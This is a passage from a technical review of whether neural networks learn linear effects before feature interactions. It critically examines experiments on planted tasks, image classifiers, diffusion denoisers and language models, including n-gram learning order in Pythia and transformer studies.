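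To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they replaced some with values drawn independently of the label. Replacing the linear coordinate reduced performance to chance, while replacing all 49 slab coordinates had no effect, even on the ranking of examples by their logits. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide fully connected network with 249 slab coordinates. When they removed the linear coordinate from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

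With a perfect linear cue, no training example penalises a network for ignoring the slabs (last row of the table above). But the networks also ignored the slabs when the linear cue was imperfect. In a second dataset, the linear coordinate was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other coordinates had seven slabs and still allowed 100%. Six fully connected networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and replacing the linear coordinate again reduced accuracy to 50%.

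The networks of Shah and colleagues classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, though the linear coordinate alone is right for only 95%. They had probably memorised most of the examples that this cue couldn't classify. Memorising removes the errors that would otherwise push a network towards a better rule, and a network can't memorise when it gets fresh examples at every step. That may be why the networks of Qiu and colleagues eventually overcame a cue with 99% agreement, while those of Shah and colleagues never overcame theirs. The tasks differ in other ways too, so confirming this explanation would require running the slab task with unlimited data.

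A slab is a curved main effect of one coordinate, not an interaction. Shah and colleagues rotate the data at random before training, so the slabs become functions with interactions among the rotated inputs. But a fully connected network trained by SGD from rotationally symmetric starting weights behaves the same way with or without the rotation. The experiment is therefore evidence that a linear effect can block more complicated ones, whether or not they are interactions. It also measures only what trained networks use, not the order in which they learned it.

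The same method gave a similar result on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on a photograph of a car or truck. Four image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles when trained on those alone.

### A weaker linear cue against a stronger interaction

In these slab tasks the cue was nearly as reliable as its competitors. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) instead varied how well a linear feature predicted the label, from chance to perfect, while keeping an XOR-type feature's match with the label at 90%. Each feature had its own 16 binary inputs. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then tested its reliance on each feature with data in which the other was uninformative.

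When the linear feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on the XOR feature, so 256 examples were enough to learn it. By the time the linear feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied more on that feature, even though it alone explains only 36% of the label's variance and the XOR feature explains 64%. The network can therefore rely more on a linear effect than on an interaction about twice as strong, but it doesn't do so when the linear effect is arbitrarily weak. The exact switching point is uncertain because there were only five runs per setting. The test measured reliance only after training, so the order in which the network learned the features is unknown.

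Hermann and Lampinen point out that the preferred feature was also easier to read from the network before training. Random hidden units pass on a single input almost intact, so a linear model fitted to their activity can recover it, but an XOR is much harder to recover. This agrees with the head start in the first gradient step. After training, Hermann and Lampinen could decode the XOR feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. In this case, the easier feature seems to have kept the network from computing the interaction, not just from using it.

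### Learning order without competition

In all the experiments above, learning one effect can reduce the error left for the other to correct. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, remove this competition by giving each feature its own output. A four-layer network receives 32 binary inputs. One output is trained to match a single input, and the other to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs is odd, which is a four-way product when the inputs are coded as plus or minus one. The two features are independent, and each fully determines its output.

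Averaged over ten runs, the network learned the single-input effect almost immediately and the four-way interaction much later, and both reached 100% accuracy on new examples. This is the cleanest support here for the weak claim, because the two effects are equally strong and learning one doesn't reduce the error on the other. So linear effects can come first without suppressing interactions. The theory predicts a large gap between a linear effect and a four-way interaction but a much smaller one for a pairwise interaction, which this experiment didn't test.

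The experiment also shows that a feature can become more prominent in the hidden units after the network has learned it, so hidden activity is a poor guide to when learning happens. The single input explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer than the interaction did, and its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the interaction. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the interaction first, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

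A more direct check compares the network's loss with a linear baseline throughout training. In *Physics of Feature Learning 1*, Liu, Zheng and Qu (2026) did this for a network with two hidden layers. As it trained, they repeatedly fitted linear regressions to predict the target from the inputs and from each hidden layer. The network's loss plateaued for several hundred steps, close to the loss of the regression on the inputs.

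The plateau looks like a linear stage, but it is evidence that the network was predicting roughly the average. The target is the sum of sin²(10·x_i) over ten Gaussian inputs. Each term is symmetric around zero and therefore uncorrelated with its input, so the best linear fit with unlimited data is a constant. The target also contains no interactions. The method would be informative on x1 + x2·x3 with balanced inputs, because the best linear model there has half the squared error of the best constant.

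### What planted tasks cannot show about natural data

In natural data, nobody knows the true rule, how often a cue disagrees with it, or how many inputs each effect involves. These experiments show that a reliable linear cue can delay or block the learning of an interaction, but they don't show how often real datasets contain such cues. For example, a photograph's background is a cue spread over many pixels, and whether a network can use it linearly depends on the images.

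These designs are also simpler than natural data. Qiu and colleagues caution that cues and true rules may share inputs in real datasets but never do in theirs. LaBonte and Muthukumar plant one cue and one interaction, although many of each may compete in practice. Their results also depend on training choices, and *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that smaller batches and larger learning rates reduce reliance on shortcuts.

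Binary inputs are another simplification. They keep every example well away from the boundary between the classes, and *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) notes that Glasgow's analysis depends on this gap. With Gaussian inputs, some examples lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, and the argument no longer holds. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof builds on Glasgow's analysis and also covers only binary data, so it does not apply to pixels or other continuous measurements.

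## Image classifiers compared with linear models and tested on altered data

No known formula separates the linear effects from the interactions in photographs, so researchers have compared a network's predictions with those of a linear classifier during training, or changed the statistics of the images and measured how the network's accuracy responded. Researchers have found a simple early stage with both methods, but much of the evidence concerns the order of data statistics, which differs from interaction order.

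### How much of a network's performance a linear classifier explains

Nakkiran and colleagues made the first direct test, in a paper that later work often cites as Kalimeris et al. because the conference version lists Dimitris Kalimeris first. They measure performance by the mutual information I(F;Y), which is the average number of bits that the network's prediction F gives about the label Y. With two equally common classes and equally many mistakes in each, I(F;Y) depends only on accuracy, and is 0 bits at 50%, 0.19 at 75%, 0.44 at 87% and 1 at 100%.

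I(F;Y|L) is the information that F adds once the prediction L of a linear classifier is known. The performance correlation is the difference between the two:

μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

Dividing this by I(F;Y) gives the share of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. If the two classifiers always agree, F adds no information about Y beyond what L gives, so the share is 1.

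Nakkiran and colleagues used four tasks with two classes each:

- handwritten digits from 0 to 4 against digits from 5 to 9
- animals against objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes
- the first five CIFAR-10 classes against the last five, which mixes animals and vehicles on both sides
- an artificial task with 100 Gaussian inputs, where the label is the sign of a weighted sum plus the sine of another weighted sum

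They trained a network with four convolutional layers on the images and a smaller fully connected network on the artificial task, repeating each experiment ten times. The table gives the shares at the step where the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. For the last column, they replaced the linear classifier with a random one that was just as accurate but made its mistakes independently of the image.

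| Task | Accuracy of the linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| First or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Sine task | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

(The paper's main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the first and last five classes, but its appendix lists them under animals and objects. The appendix is almost certainly right, because a random classifier with 58% accuracy can explain only about 0.03 of the performance of an equally accurate network.)

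These shares are high, but the network could still be learning something non-linear early on. If both classifiers make equally many mistakes in each class, a share of 0.80 at 75% accuracy means that they disagree on about 15% of images. For the first and last five classes, the figure is about 21%. The classifiers could also disagree because the network is computing a different linear function. But on this task, Nakkiran and colleagues chose the linear classifier that best matched the network's predictions, so most of the 21% probably comes from non-linearity.

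The random classifier is also a weak control because images differ in difficulty, and two unrelated classifiers will tend to get the same easy ones right. Suppose that two classifiers both get the easier half of the images right and guess independently on the other half. Each is 75% accurate, and each explains 0.61 of the other's performance. That is about twice the random classifier's 0.31 and closer to the linear classifier's 0.80. A better control would be a non-linear classifier of the same accuracy, trained separately on the same images.

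### A weak linear effect that still came early

The task of separating the first five classes from the last five comes closest to testing the strong claim. A classifier with 58% accuracy has a correlation of 0.16 with the label, so it explains only 2.6% of the label's variance. An 18-layer network eventually exceeded 90% accuracy on the same task, explaining at least 64% of the variance. The linear part of this task is weak compared with what a network can learn from the images, yet the network's early predictions were close to linear. This would not be expected if the strength of an effect alone determined how early a network learns it.

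However, this compares all the linear effects combined with everything else combined. The non-linear remainder could consist of thousands of interactions that are each much weaker than the strongest linear effect. It could also contain curved main effects of single pixels, which a linear classifier also misses.

After the early stage, the performance correlation levelled off near the linear classifier's information about the label, and it stayed there even after the network fit every training image. The network therefore kept getting right the images that the linear classifier got right. This differs from the planted tasks in which a network put too much weight on a misleading cue and then partly corrected the excess.

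Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the analysis with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers in place of the linear classifier. They trained these to reproduce the final predictions of the 18-layer network, and then compared them with its earlier checkpoints:

| Simpler model | Share explained by the model | Share explained by a random classifier of equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.68 | 0.20 |
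| Four layers | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Six layers | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The curves levelled off one after another, as expected if the large network first learns what shallower networks can represent. The separation was less clear for four and six layers, and Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity. The number of layers also does not measure interaction order, because even one ReLU unit can contain an interaction among all its input pixels.

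All of these comparisons use real test images, so they don't show that the network is linear on other inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues also used small steps to examine the early phase closely, with a learning rate of 0.001 for the convolutional networks in the linear comparison. This makes a short linear phase easier to see, but the number of steps it lasted is a poor guide to training with ordinary learning rates.

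### Training on copies with simpler statistics

Refinetti and colleagues proposed the distributional simplicity bias, the claim that networks use low-order data statistics before higher-order ones.

To test this, Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on artificial copies of CIFAR-10 and measured their accuracy on the real test images. One copy replaces each class with random draws from a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance as the real images in the class. A Gaussian is completely determined by its mean and covariance, so this copy keeps no other information about the images. Two richer copies contain images from generative networks. For one, they trained a separate generator on each class, and for the other they used existing images from a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step.

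They started a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, from the same weights on each dataset. Its accuracy on real images matched that of normal training for

- about 50 steps on the Gaussian copy
- about 1,000 steps on the copy from the class generators
- about 2,000 steps on the copy from the diffusion model

With batches of 128 images, 50 steps cover about an eighth of one pass through the 50,000 training images, and 2,000 steps cover about five of the 200 passes. Means and covariances are therefore sufficient for only a very short part of training. Refinetti and colleagues found the same sequence in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches.

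They also considered whether random starting weights might cause the effect, since adding up many inputs with random weights tends to hide their higher-order statistics. To test this, they took a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, which has large and strongly correlated weights. When they retrained it on CIFAR-10 and its copies, it learned faster but in the same sequence.

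The two-layer network and a small convolutional network trained on a Gaussian copy of CIFAR-100 at first matched the same networks trained on the real images, but the deeper networks diverged very early. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, too few to estimate the covariance of more than a thousand pixels accurately, so an inaccurate copy may partly explain the early divergence. Another possible explanation is that the Gaussian stage in deep networks is so short on some datasets that it hardly matters.

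The three copies also don't separate third-order statistics from fourth-order ones. Refinetti and colleagues wanted copies that matched the data's cumulants (higher-order averages with the contribution of lower orders removed) up to a chosen order and had none beyond it, but no such distributions exist above the second order. The two richer copies approximate all orders, one more accurately than the other. So the sequence from 50 to 2,000 steps shows that better approximations last longer, but only the Gaussian copy isolates particular orders, the first and second.

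The richer copies give some evidence that networks don't use higher-order statistics in full. The third- and fourth-order cumulants probably differ between these copies and from those of the real images, yet training on them gave matching accuracy long after the Gaussian copy had fallen behind. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant matters at that stage, such as its structure along a few directions.

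### Testing on images with swapped statistics

Equal accuracy doesn't mean that two networks respond to the same features, since they could be right about different images. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Nora Belrose and colleagues reverse the design. They train networks on real images and then test the checkpoints on altered ones. If a network relies only on low-order statistics, they argue, two things should happen:

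- Giving images of one class the low-order statistics of another should make the network assign them to the other class.
- Removing all higher-order information should not reduce the network's accuracy.

For the swap, they apply a map of the form

T(x) = A·(x − m) + m′

to every image x in the original class. Here m and m′ are the mean images of the original class and the target class, and the matrix A changes the covariance of the first class into that of the second. Among all maps that do this for Gaussian data, this one moves the images the least on average. An edited picture of an aeroplane can therefore have the second-order statistics of a bird while keeping much of its original detail. In a simpler swap, they change each pixel's range of values to match the target class without directly changing how pixels vary together.

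To remove information, they generate images that are as random as possible while preserving chosen statistics. To preserve only each pixel's distribution, they draw every pixel independently. To preserve only the means and covariances, they draw images from a Gaussian distribution. They also generate versions that keep pixel values within the valid range, including one that matches third-order statistics.

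The main networks were the convolutional ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, each in several sizes. Training took 65,536 steps with batches of 128. On CIFAR-10, swapping means and covariances worked best early in training. After 1,024 steps, ConvNeXt assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the target class. Chance is 10%, and a network unaffected by the edit should score well below that because it would classify the images by their original class. The simpler swap of pixel values worked best at 512 steps. Accuracy on images with independent pixels also peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on Gaussian images.

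Later, the networks lost this sensitivity, and their accuracy on the altered images often fell below chance. Model size made very little difference. The peaks fell within the first 2,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising. But Belrose and colleagues also trained another convolutional network using SGD with momentum and no warm-up, and it, like every other network they tested, scored substantially above 10% on the swapped images.

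Simple and unusual datasets behaved differently. On handwritten digits and small greyscale pictures of clothing, networks lost little of their early sensitivity, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic images of these kinds. On photographs of house numbers, no network did better than chance on the first-order images. The digits vary so much in colour, font and background that the average image carries little information about the digit, so networks evidently have to start by learning something else.

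### Keeping a simple rule and losing sensitivity to it

These results seem to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that networks retain what they learn in the linear stage. But that study tested networks on real images, where simple and complex features usually indicate the same class, while the swap makes them indicate different classes.

Suppose the linear part of a network raises the target class's logit by 1 relative to the original class's. Early in training, the rest of the network lowers it by 0.4, so the network predicts the target class. Later, the linear part still raises it by 1, but the rest lowers it by 3, so the network predicts the original class. The later loss of sensitivity could therefore occur in a network that keeps every linear effect and adds stronger interactions. Tracking the logits would show whether that happened.

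The images with independent pixels allow a more exact test for interactions. If a network's logit is a sum of functions of single pixels, its average over a class depends only on how each pixel is distributed, so it must be the same for the real images and the independent-pixel versions. Any difference must come from interactions, although the test would miss interactions that average out.

Accuracy is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how much the logit varies. For example, a network might add up 100 pixels, each with mean +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with every other pixel. The sum has a mean of ±10 and a standard deviation of 55, which gives an accuracy of about 57%. If the pixels are drawn independently, the standard deviation falls to 10 and the accuracy rises to 84%, even though the network is the same. This could explain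 why Belrose and colleagues found that, on some datasets, certain networks were briefly more accurate on images with independent pixels than on real ones.

### Higher-order statistics without interactions

The single sigmoid unit that Refinetti and colleagues studied is the clearest case of a model using higher-order statistics without learning feature interactions. Its boundary stays straight throughout training, while the direction of that boundary comes to depend on class means, then covariances and finally fourth-order statistics.

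Refinetti and colleagues also trained the unit on Gaussian copies of the data. It matched normal training only at the very beginning when the copy had the correct means but no other class structure, and for longer when the copy also had the correct covariance.

A linear classifier can use the covariance between inputs to improve its accuracy. Suppose, for example, that two Gaussian classes have means that differ by 1 in x1 and not at all in x2, and that within each class both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Weighting the inputs by the difference between the means leaves only x1, which is 69% accurate. Fisher's linear discriminant multiplies that difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives x1 − 0.8·x2 and is 80% accurate. On its own, x2 carries no information about the class, but it is correlated with the noise in x1, so subtracting 0.8·x2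 removes much of that noise. Both classifiers are weighted sums of the inputs and contain no interaction.

*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) uses the same unit to show that higher-order correlations can improve classification, but the improvement here comes from choosing better linear weights. Refinetti and colleagues write that the unit "did not learn an increasingly complex function", and that neither kind of simplicity bias directly implies the other.

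The mismatch also runs the other way, because a network can learn an interaction from covariances alone. Let x1 and x2 be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, with a correlation of +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other. The difference between the two log-probabilities, which is the best logit for this task, is

(4/3)·x1·x2

This is a pure interaction, even though the two classes are Gaussian and differ only in their covariance. The Gaussian copy of CIFAR-10 gives each class its own covariance, so a network trained on it can learn pairwise interactions of this kind. The match during the first 50 steps therefore doesn't show that the ResNet18 was learning linear effects, or that it wasn't yet learning interactions.

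The simplest copy that Refinetti and colleagues made is a better control for that question. Its classes have the correct means, but its pixels vary independently, so the best logits are sums of functions of single pixels. A network that did better on real images than one trained on this copy would be using information about how pixels vary together. But it might be using that information to set linear weights, as Fisher's discriminant does.

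Refinetti and colleagues change the training data, which reveals which statistics influenced the weights, while Belrose and colleagues change the test data, which reveals which statistics the learned function responds to. In the example with 80% accuracy, the covariance determined the weight on x2, but the function's average output over any dataset depends only on the means. Interactions are a property of the function, so changing the test data comes closer to testing for them, provided that researchers measure logits and not just accuracy.

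### Denoisers, where covariances do correspond to linear effects

Recent work has mostly extended the results on data statistics to new tasks and datasets. (Some of it uses the term simplicity bias for something else. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measure how sensitive image models are to different frequencies, not the order in which they learn.)

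Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a U-Net, a type of convolutional network, to remove noise added to greyscale CIFAR-10 images. During training, they tested it on real images and on images drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. For about 1,000 steps, the loss was the same on both. After that, the network did better on the real images, which shows that it had begun to use their higher-order statistics. The same sequence appeared with photographs of faces.

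The denoiser result is stronger evidence for early linear learning than the corresponding result for classifiers. For Gaussian data, the best estimate of a clean pixel is a weighted sum of the noisy pixels plus a constant. The average squared error of any such linear denoiser depends only on the mean and covariance of the images, so it is the same on real images and their Gaussian copies. A linear network would therefore produce the matching losses seen in the first 1,000 steps, and the gap that follows can only come from non-linear effects. Matching losses don't prove that the network was linear, since non-linear errors could cancel. The later effects could also be curved main effects as well as interactions.

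A network that uses covariances first may be learning either interactions or linear effects first, depending on what it predicts. A classifier predicts a label, so a covariance that differs between classes corresponds to a product of two pixels, which is an interaction. A denoiser predicts one pixel from the others, so a covariance between two pixels corresponds to a linear effect of one on the other.

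Bardone and colleagues also analysed a simple non-linear denoiser with one hidden unit. Its inputs are d-dimensional noise with two special directions. One has a larger variance than the noise, and the other has the same variance but a non-Gaussian distribution. Learning the first direction takes about d examples, and learning the second takes at least about d³. For d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 examples for the first and a million for the second. But if the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, learning the non-Gaussian direction also takes only about d examples, because, as with staircases, learning something easy can help a network find something harder.

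### Textures and the gap on real images

That theoretical gap is far larger than any seen with photographs. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026) tries to explain why. It describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If shifting the images doesn't change their statistics, the amplitudes determine the covariances between pixels, and the phases carry only higher-order statistics, including those that make up edges.

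In one experiment, a two-layer network was trained to distinguish 16-by-16-pixel patches of cotton from patches of lace. It was then tested on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases had been swapped between the two classes. After an initial search period, the network performed about equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes. With further training, its performance on the swapped patches worsened relative to its performance on the ordinary ones, which means it had started to use phases.

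The experiment supports the claim that networks use low-order statistics before higher-order ones, but it does not show them learning linear effects before interactions. When the statistics don't depend on position, every pixel has the same mean, so the class means can differ only in overall brightness. The squared amplitude of a wave is a weighted sum of products of two pixels, including the squares of single pixels. Apart from brightness, the network therefore learns mostly pairwise interactions and curved main effects at first, neither of which is linear.

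Ricci and colleagues then proved how hard phases are to learn on their own. Their theorem covers a single unit trained to distinguish two classes that differ only in the phase of one wave, with inputs that have equal variance in every direction. With N inputs, SGD fails if it has far fewer than N³ examples and succeeds with somewhat more than N³·log²(N). For a patch of 256 pixels, N³ is about 17 million. Yet in the texture experiment, they found no large gap between the point where performance first improved and the point where the network began to use phases.

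The explanation they propose is that real images don't have equal variance in every direction. Slow waves are much stronger than fast ones, with amplitudes that fall roughly in proportion to 1/frequency. To test this, they trained networks on three versions of the texture data:

- the original patches
- patches in which every amplitude is 1, so that only phases distinguish the classes and no wave is stronger than another
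- patches in which both classes have the amplitudes of one class, so that only phases distinguish them but slow waves are still stronger

Setting every amplitude to 1 delayed learning considerably. Learning was much faster when both classes had the same natural amplitudes, even though these contained no information about the class. Experiments with a ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten classes, and with CIFAR-100, gave the same pattern. In their theoretical analysis, Ricci and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed falls from about N³ to little more than N if the relevant wave is among the strongest.

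This agrees with the eigenvalue formula of Karkada and colleagues, under which networks learn a product of high-variance components quickly. It also partly supports the concern of Biderman and colleagues about whether the observed order reflects the network or the data. At least the size of the delay depends on the data, because changing the amplitudes changes how soon the same network learns the same kind of phase information.

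## Language models and interactions among tokens

Text is easier to take apart than a photograph, because it consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) and researchers can count how often each token, pair or triple occurs. A language model reads the preceding text, called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit for coming next. If the context tokens don't interact, the logit of a candidate w is a sum:

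L(w) = b(w) + g_1(w, last token) + g_2(w, second-to-last token) + …

The constant b(w) reflects how common w is in general, and each g is the main effect of one context token. Tokens are categories, so for each candidate w, a main effect is a list with one number for each possible context token. With one-hot coding, any such list is a weighted sum of the indicators, so main effects and linear effects are the same in text.

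Suppose a model gives "bun" a logit of 5 after "hot dog", 1 after "cold dog", and 0 after "hot day" and "cold day". Changing "day" to "dog" raises the logit by 5 after "hot" but by only 1 after "cold", so no sum of separate contributions from each word fits all four logits. The finite difference introduced earlier is 5 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 4, and it would be zero without an interaction.

### Why n-gram length is not interaction order

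Most studies of learning order in text compare language models with n-gram models, which use counts from a corpus to predict the next token from the previous n − 1 tokens. A unigram model ignores the context and has only the constant b(w). A bigram model adds the main effect of the last token. A trigram model can contain main effects of the last two tokens and an interaction between them. An n-gram model can contain interactions of order up to n − 1.

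A trigram model doesn't have to contain any interactions, though. If the last two tokens contribute separately to the logit, the model is a sum of main effects. A main effect can also reach much further back than the n-grams researchers usually count. If "goalkeeper" makes "penalty" more likely thirty tokens later, whatever comes in between, an n-gram model needs n = 31 to capture that main effect.

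Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, split the trigram log-probability into the bigram log-probability plus whatever the second-to-last token adds. They used linear regression to predict each quantity from the hidden activations of a fully trained model with a billion parameters. In the best layer, R² was 0.76 for the whole trigram log-probability but only 0.18 for the added part. A model can therefore appear to represent trigram statistics when it mostly represents unigram and bigram statistics. Noise in the counts of rare trigrams may also have lowered the second R². The added part includes the main effect of the second-to-last token, so it doesn't isolate the interaction.

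### Pythia models on text with simple statistics

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues also tested language models with the approach they used for images. They used Pythia models, which have public checkpoints, in sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated random text from the unigram and bigram frequencies of Pythia's training corpus, and from the 3-gram and 4-gram frequencies of part of it. Then they measured each checkpoint's loss on these texts.

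The loss on unigram and bigram text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text, then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps, so the low points come within the first 0.2% of training. Different random seeds gave almost the same curves, and a longer learning-rate warm-up didn't consistently change their shape.

The best prediction on unigram text ignores the context, so the rise in loss suggests that the models had begun to use context tokens. The best prediction on bigram text uses only the last token, so the rise there suggests that the models had begun to use earlier tokens as well, but these could contribute through main effects or interactions. Going from unigrams to bigrams means going from constants to main effects, so the clearest part of this experiment does not test whether main effects come before interactions. The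 3-gram and 4-gram texts can contain interactions, but the loss on them had no early low point. On 3-gram text, the loss only levelled off around the time it was rising on unigram and bigram text.

Belrose and colleagues also proved that n-gram frequencies are moments of one-hot coded text, which lets them treat these results as a case of distributional simplicity bias. Their definition of an n-gram includes tokens with gaps between them, such as "the" and "dog" with any one word in between. They left n-grams with gaps out of the experiments because they would have taken too much memory. In a sequence of ten tokens, only 9 of the 45 pairs are adjacent, so the experiments covered a small part of the second-order statistics.

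They attribute the final fall in loss to in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to the text it has read so far. Early in training, the largest model's loss was the same at every position in a sequence. After step 8,000, its loss on bigram text fell as the sequence went on, as if the model was recognising the kind of text it had been given. This requires earlier tokens to change how the model uses the last one, which is an interaction. So the late improvement on the simplest text probably reflects complex effects.

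### The same order in longer n-grams and other architectures

Before these tests, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that the predictions of several kinds of language model first approach the unigram distribution and then move away from it. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained a model with 124 million parameters five times. Its predictions were most similar to those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and later to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models, in that order.

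The sequence isn't specific to transformers. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found it in 1,418 checkpoints of transformer, Mamba and RWKV models. When they trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order, the log-probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards.

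They also fitted a regression that predicts each model's log-probabilities from the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The unigram coefficient rose first, while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. The unigram coefficient then fell as the 5-gram coefficient rose.

The similarity coefficient is more informative about interaction order. The similarity score compares a word's vector with the average vector of all the words before it, which is close to adding up a separate contribution from each earlier word. The score therefore behaves much like a set of main effects spread over the whole context. Its coefficient rose together with the unigram coefficient, before the 5-gram coefficient. This suggests that models learn some main effects of distant words before they learn long n-grams, as one would expect if interaction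 order matters more than length. But the regression didn't include bigrams, so part of the early rise may come from the immediately preceding word.

### A bigram subnetwork that outlasts the bigram stage

A model does not finish learning bigrams when its predictions are most similar to a bigram model's. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for a small part of each model that makes bigram predictions on its own. They froze the model's weights and trained a mask that sets some of them to zero, with a penalty for keeping many. About 10 million weights were enough, whatever the model's size. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding weights produced log-probabilities that correlated at 0.96 with those of a bigram model.

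In that model, the subnetworks reproduced bigrams best around step 4,000, early in training but more than 2,000 steps after the full model most resembled bigrams. They were still present at the end of training, though less compact. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at step 143,000.

The full model apparently moves away from bigrams because it adds other effects, not because it loses the main effect of the last token. Similarly, the linear share in the earlier worked example falls while the linear effect grows. Studies that date each stage by peak similarity therefore place the end of bigram learning too early and make the stages look more separate than they are. In this model, bigram learning continued for thousands of steps after the model began to use longer contexts.

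Searching for a mask can also find structure that training didn't create. Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks even in randomly initialised models, although these matched bigrams less well. Removing the subnetworks from fully trained models drastically worsened their predictions, which is stronger evidence that trained models use them.

### Copies of a corpus with limited interaction order

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, controlled interaction order instead of n-gram length. Their main task was to predict a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. An attention layer updates each position with a weighted sum over the other positions. Ordinary attention computes the weights from the tokens, so even one layer can create interactions. To limit the interaction order, Rende and colleagues used factored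 attention, in which the weights depend only on the positions.

With one layer of factored attention, the logits for the hidden token are a sum of one contribution from each context token, so the model has only main effects. A two-layer model squares the output of the first layer before passing it to the second. Squaring a sum produces products of contributions from two tokens, as in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². Each further layer squares again, which doubles the number of tokens that a product can include. Connections that skip the squaring preserve the lower-order terms.

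A model with n layers can therefore join up to 2^(n−1) context tokens. Rende and colleagues count the predicted token as well, which gives 2^(n−1) + 1:

| Layers | Highest order, counting the predicted token | Context tokens that can interact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 (main effects only) |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 6 | 33 | 32 |

The first experiment used a planted task with sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10. The probability of a sequence depended on products of four tokens, so each token depended on three-way interactions among the others. A one-layer model did no better than the best possible main-effects model, and a two-layer model did no better than the best pairwise model. The loss of a three-layer model plateaued at the main-effects level, then at the pairwise level, before the model learned the full interaction.

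Lower-order fits helped even though the task contained only four-token products, because those products, like AND, also contain lower-order effects. So the network was learning the simpler parts of the planted products first.

The architecture also favours this order. Main effects depend only on weights in the last layer, while a pairwise interaction in a two-layer model depends on the product of one weight from the last layer and two from the first. If all weights start at zero, the first layer has no gradient and only the last layer can learn, so training begins at a saddle point for the interactions. In the three-layer model, the layers did change in order from last to first. Ordinary transformers lack this strict separation, so the plateaus in this task don't show that these models would learn in the same order.

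To test an ordinary transformer, Rende and colleagues used factored models to make copies of real text in which tokens interact only up to a limited order. They trained each factored model on the corpus, then repeatedly replaced tokens in real sentences with tokens sampled from the model's predictions. One lowest-order copy of a story about a restless cat contained the words "very hungry lion the with not could play". They then trained a transformer with four attention blocks on the original text and measured its loss on the copies.

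On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the losses on all copies stayed close together for about 20 epochs and then separated. The loss on low-order copies stopped improving after about 60 epochs, while the loss on a copy made by an ordinary transformer, with no limit on order, continued to fall. A second corpus, of simple children's stories, gave more detail:

- On the copy of order 3, the loss barely changed after step 10,000.
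- On the copy of order 9, it improved until about step 30,000.
- On the copy of order 33 and the unlimited copy, it was still falling at step 100,000.

A small model that predicts the next token gave a similar result, with the loss on low-order copies levelling off within 500 steps.

These results support the claim that transformers learn lower-order interactions before higher-order ones in real text. They don't show whether main effects come before interactions, because even the lowest-order copies contain interactions between pairs of context tokens. A copy made with a single layer of factored attention would have made it possible to test this.

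The copies may also differ in ways other than interaction order. The factored models with more layers have more weights and fitted the stories better overall. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may leave residual correlations. Each copy starts from real sentences, so some of the original high-order structure could remain.

### Are short patterns learned first because they are more frequent?

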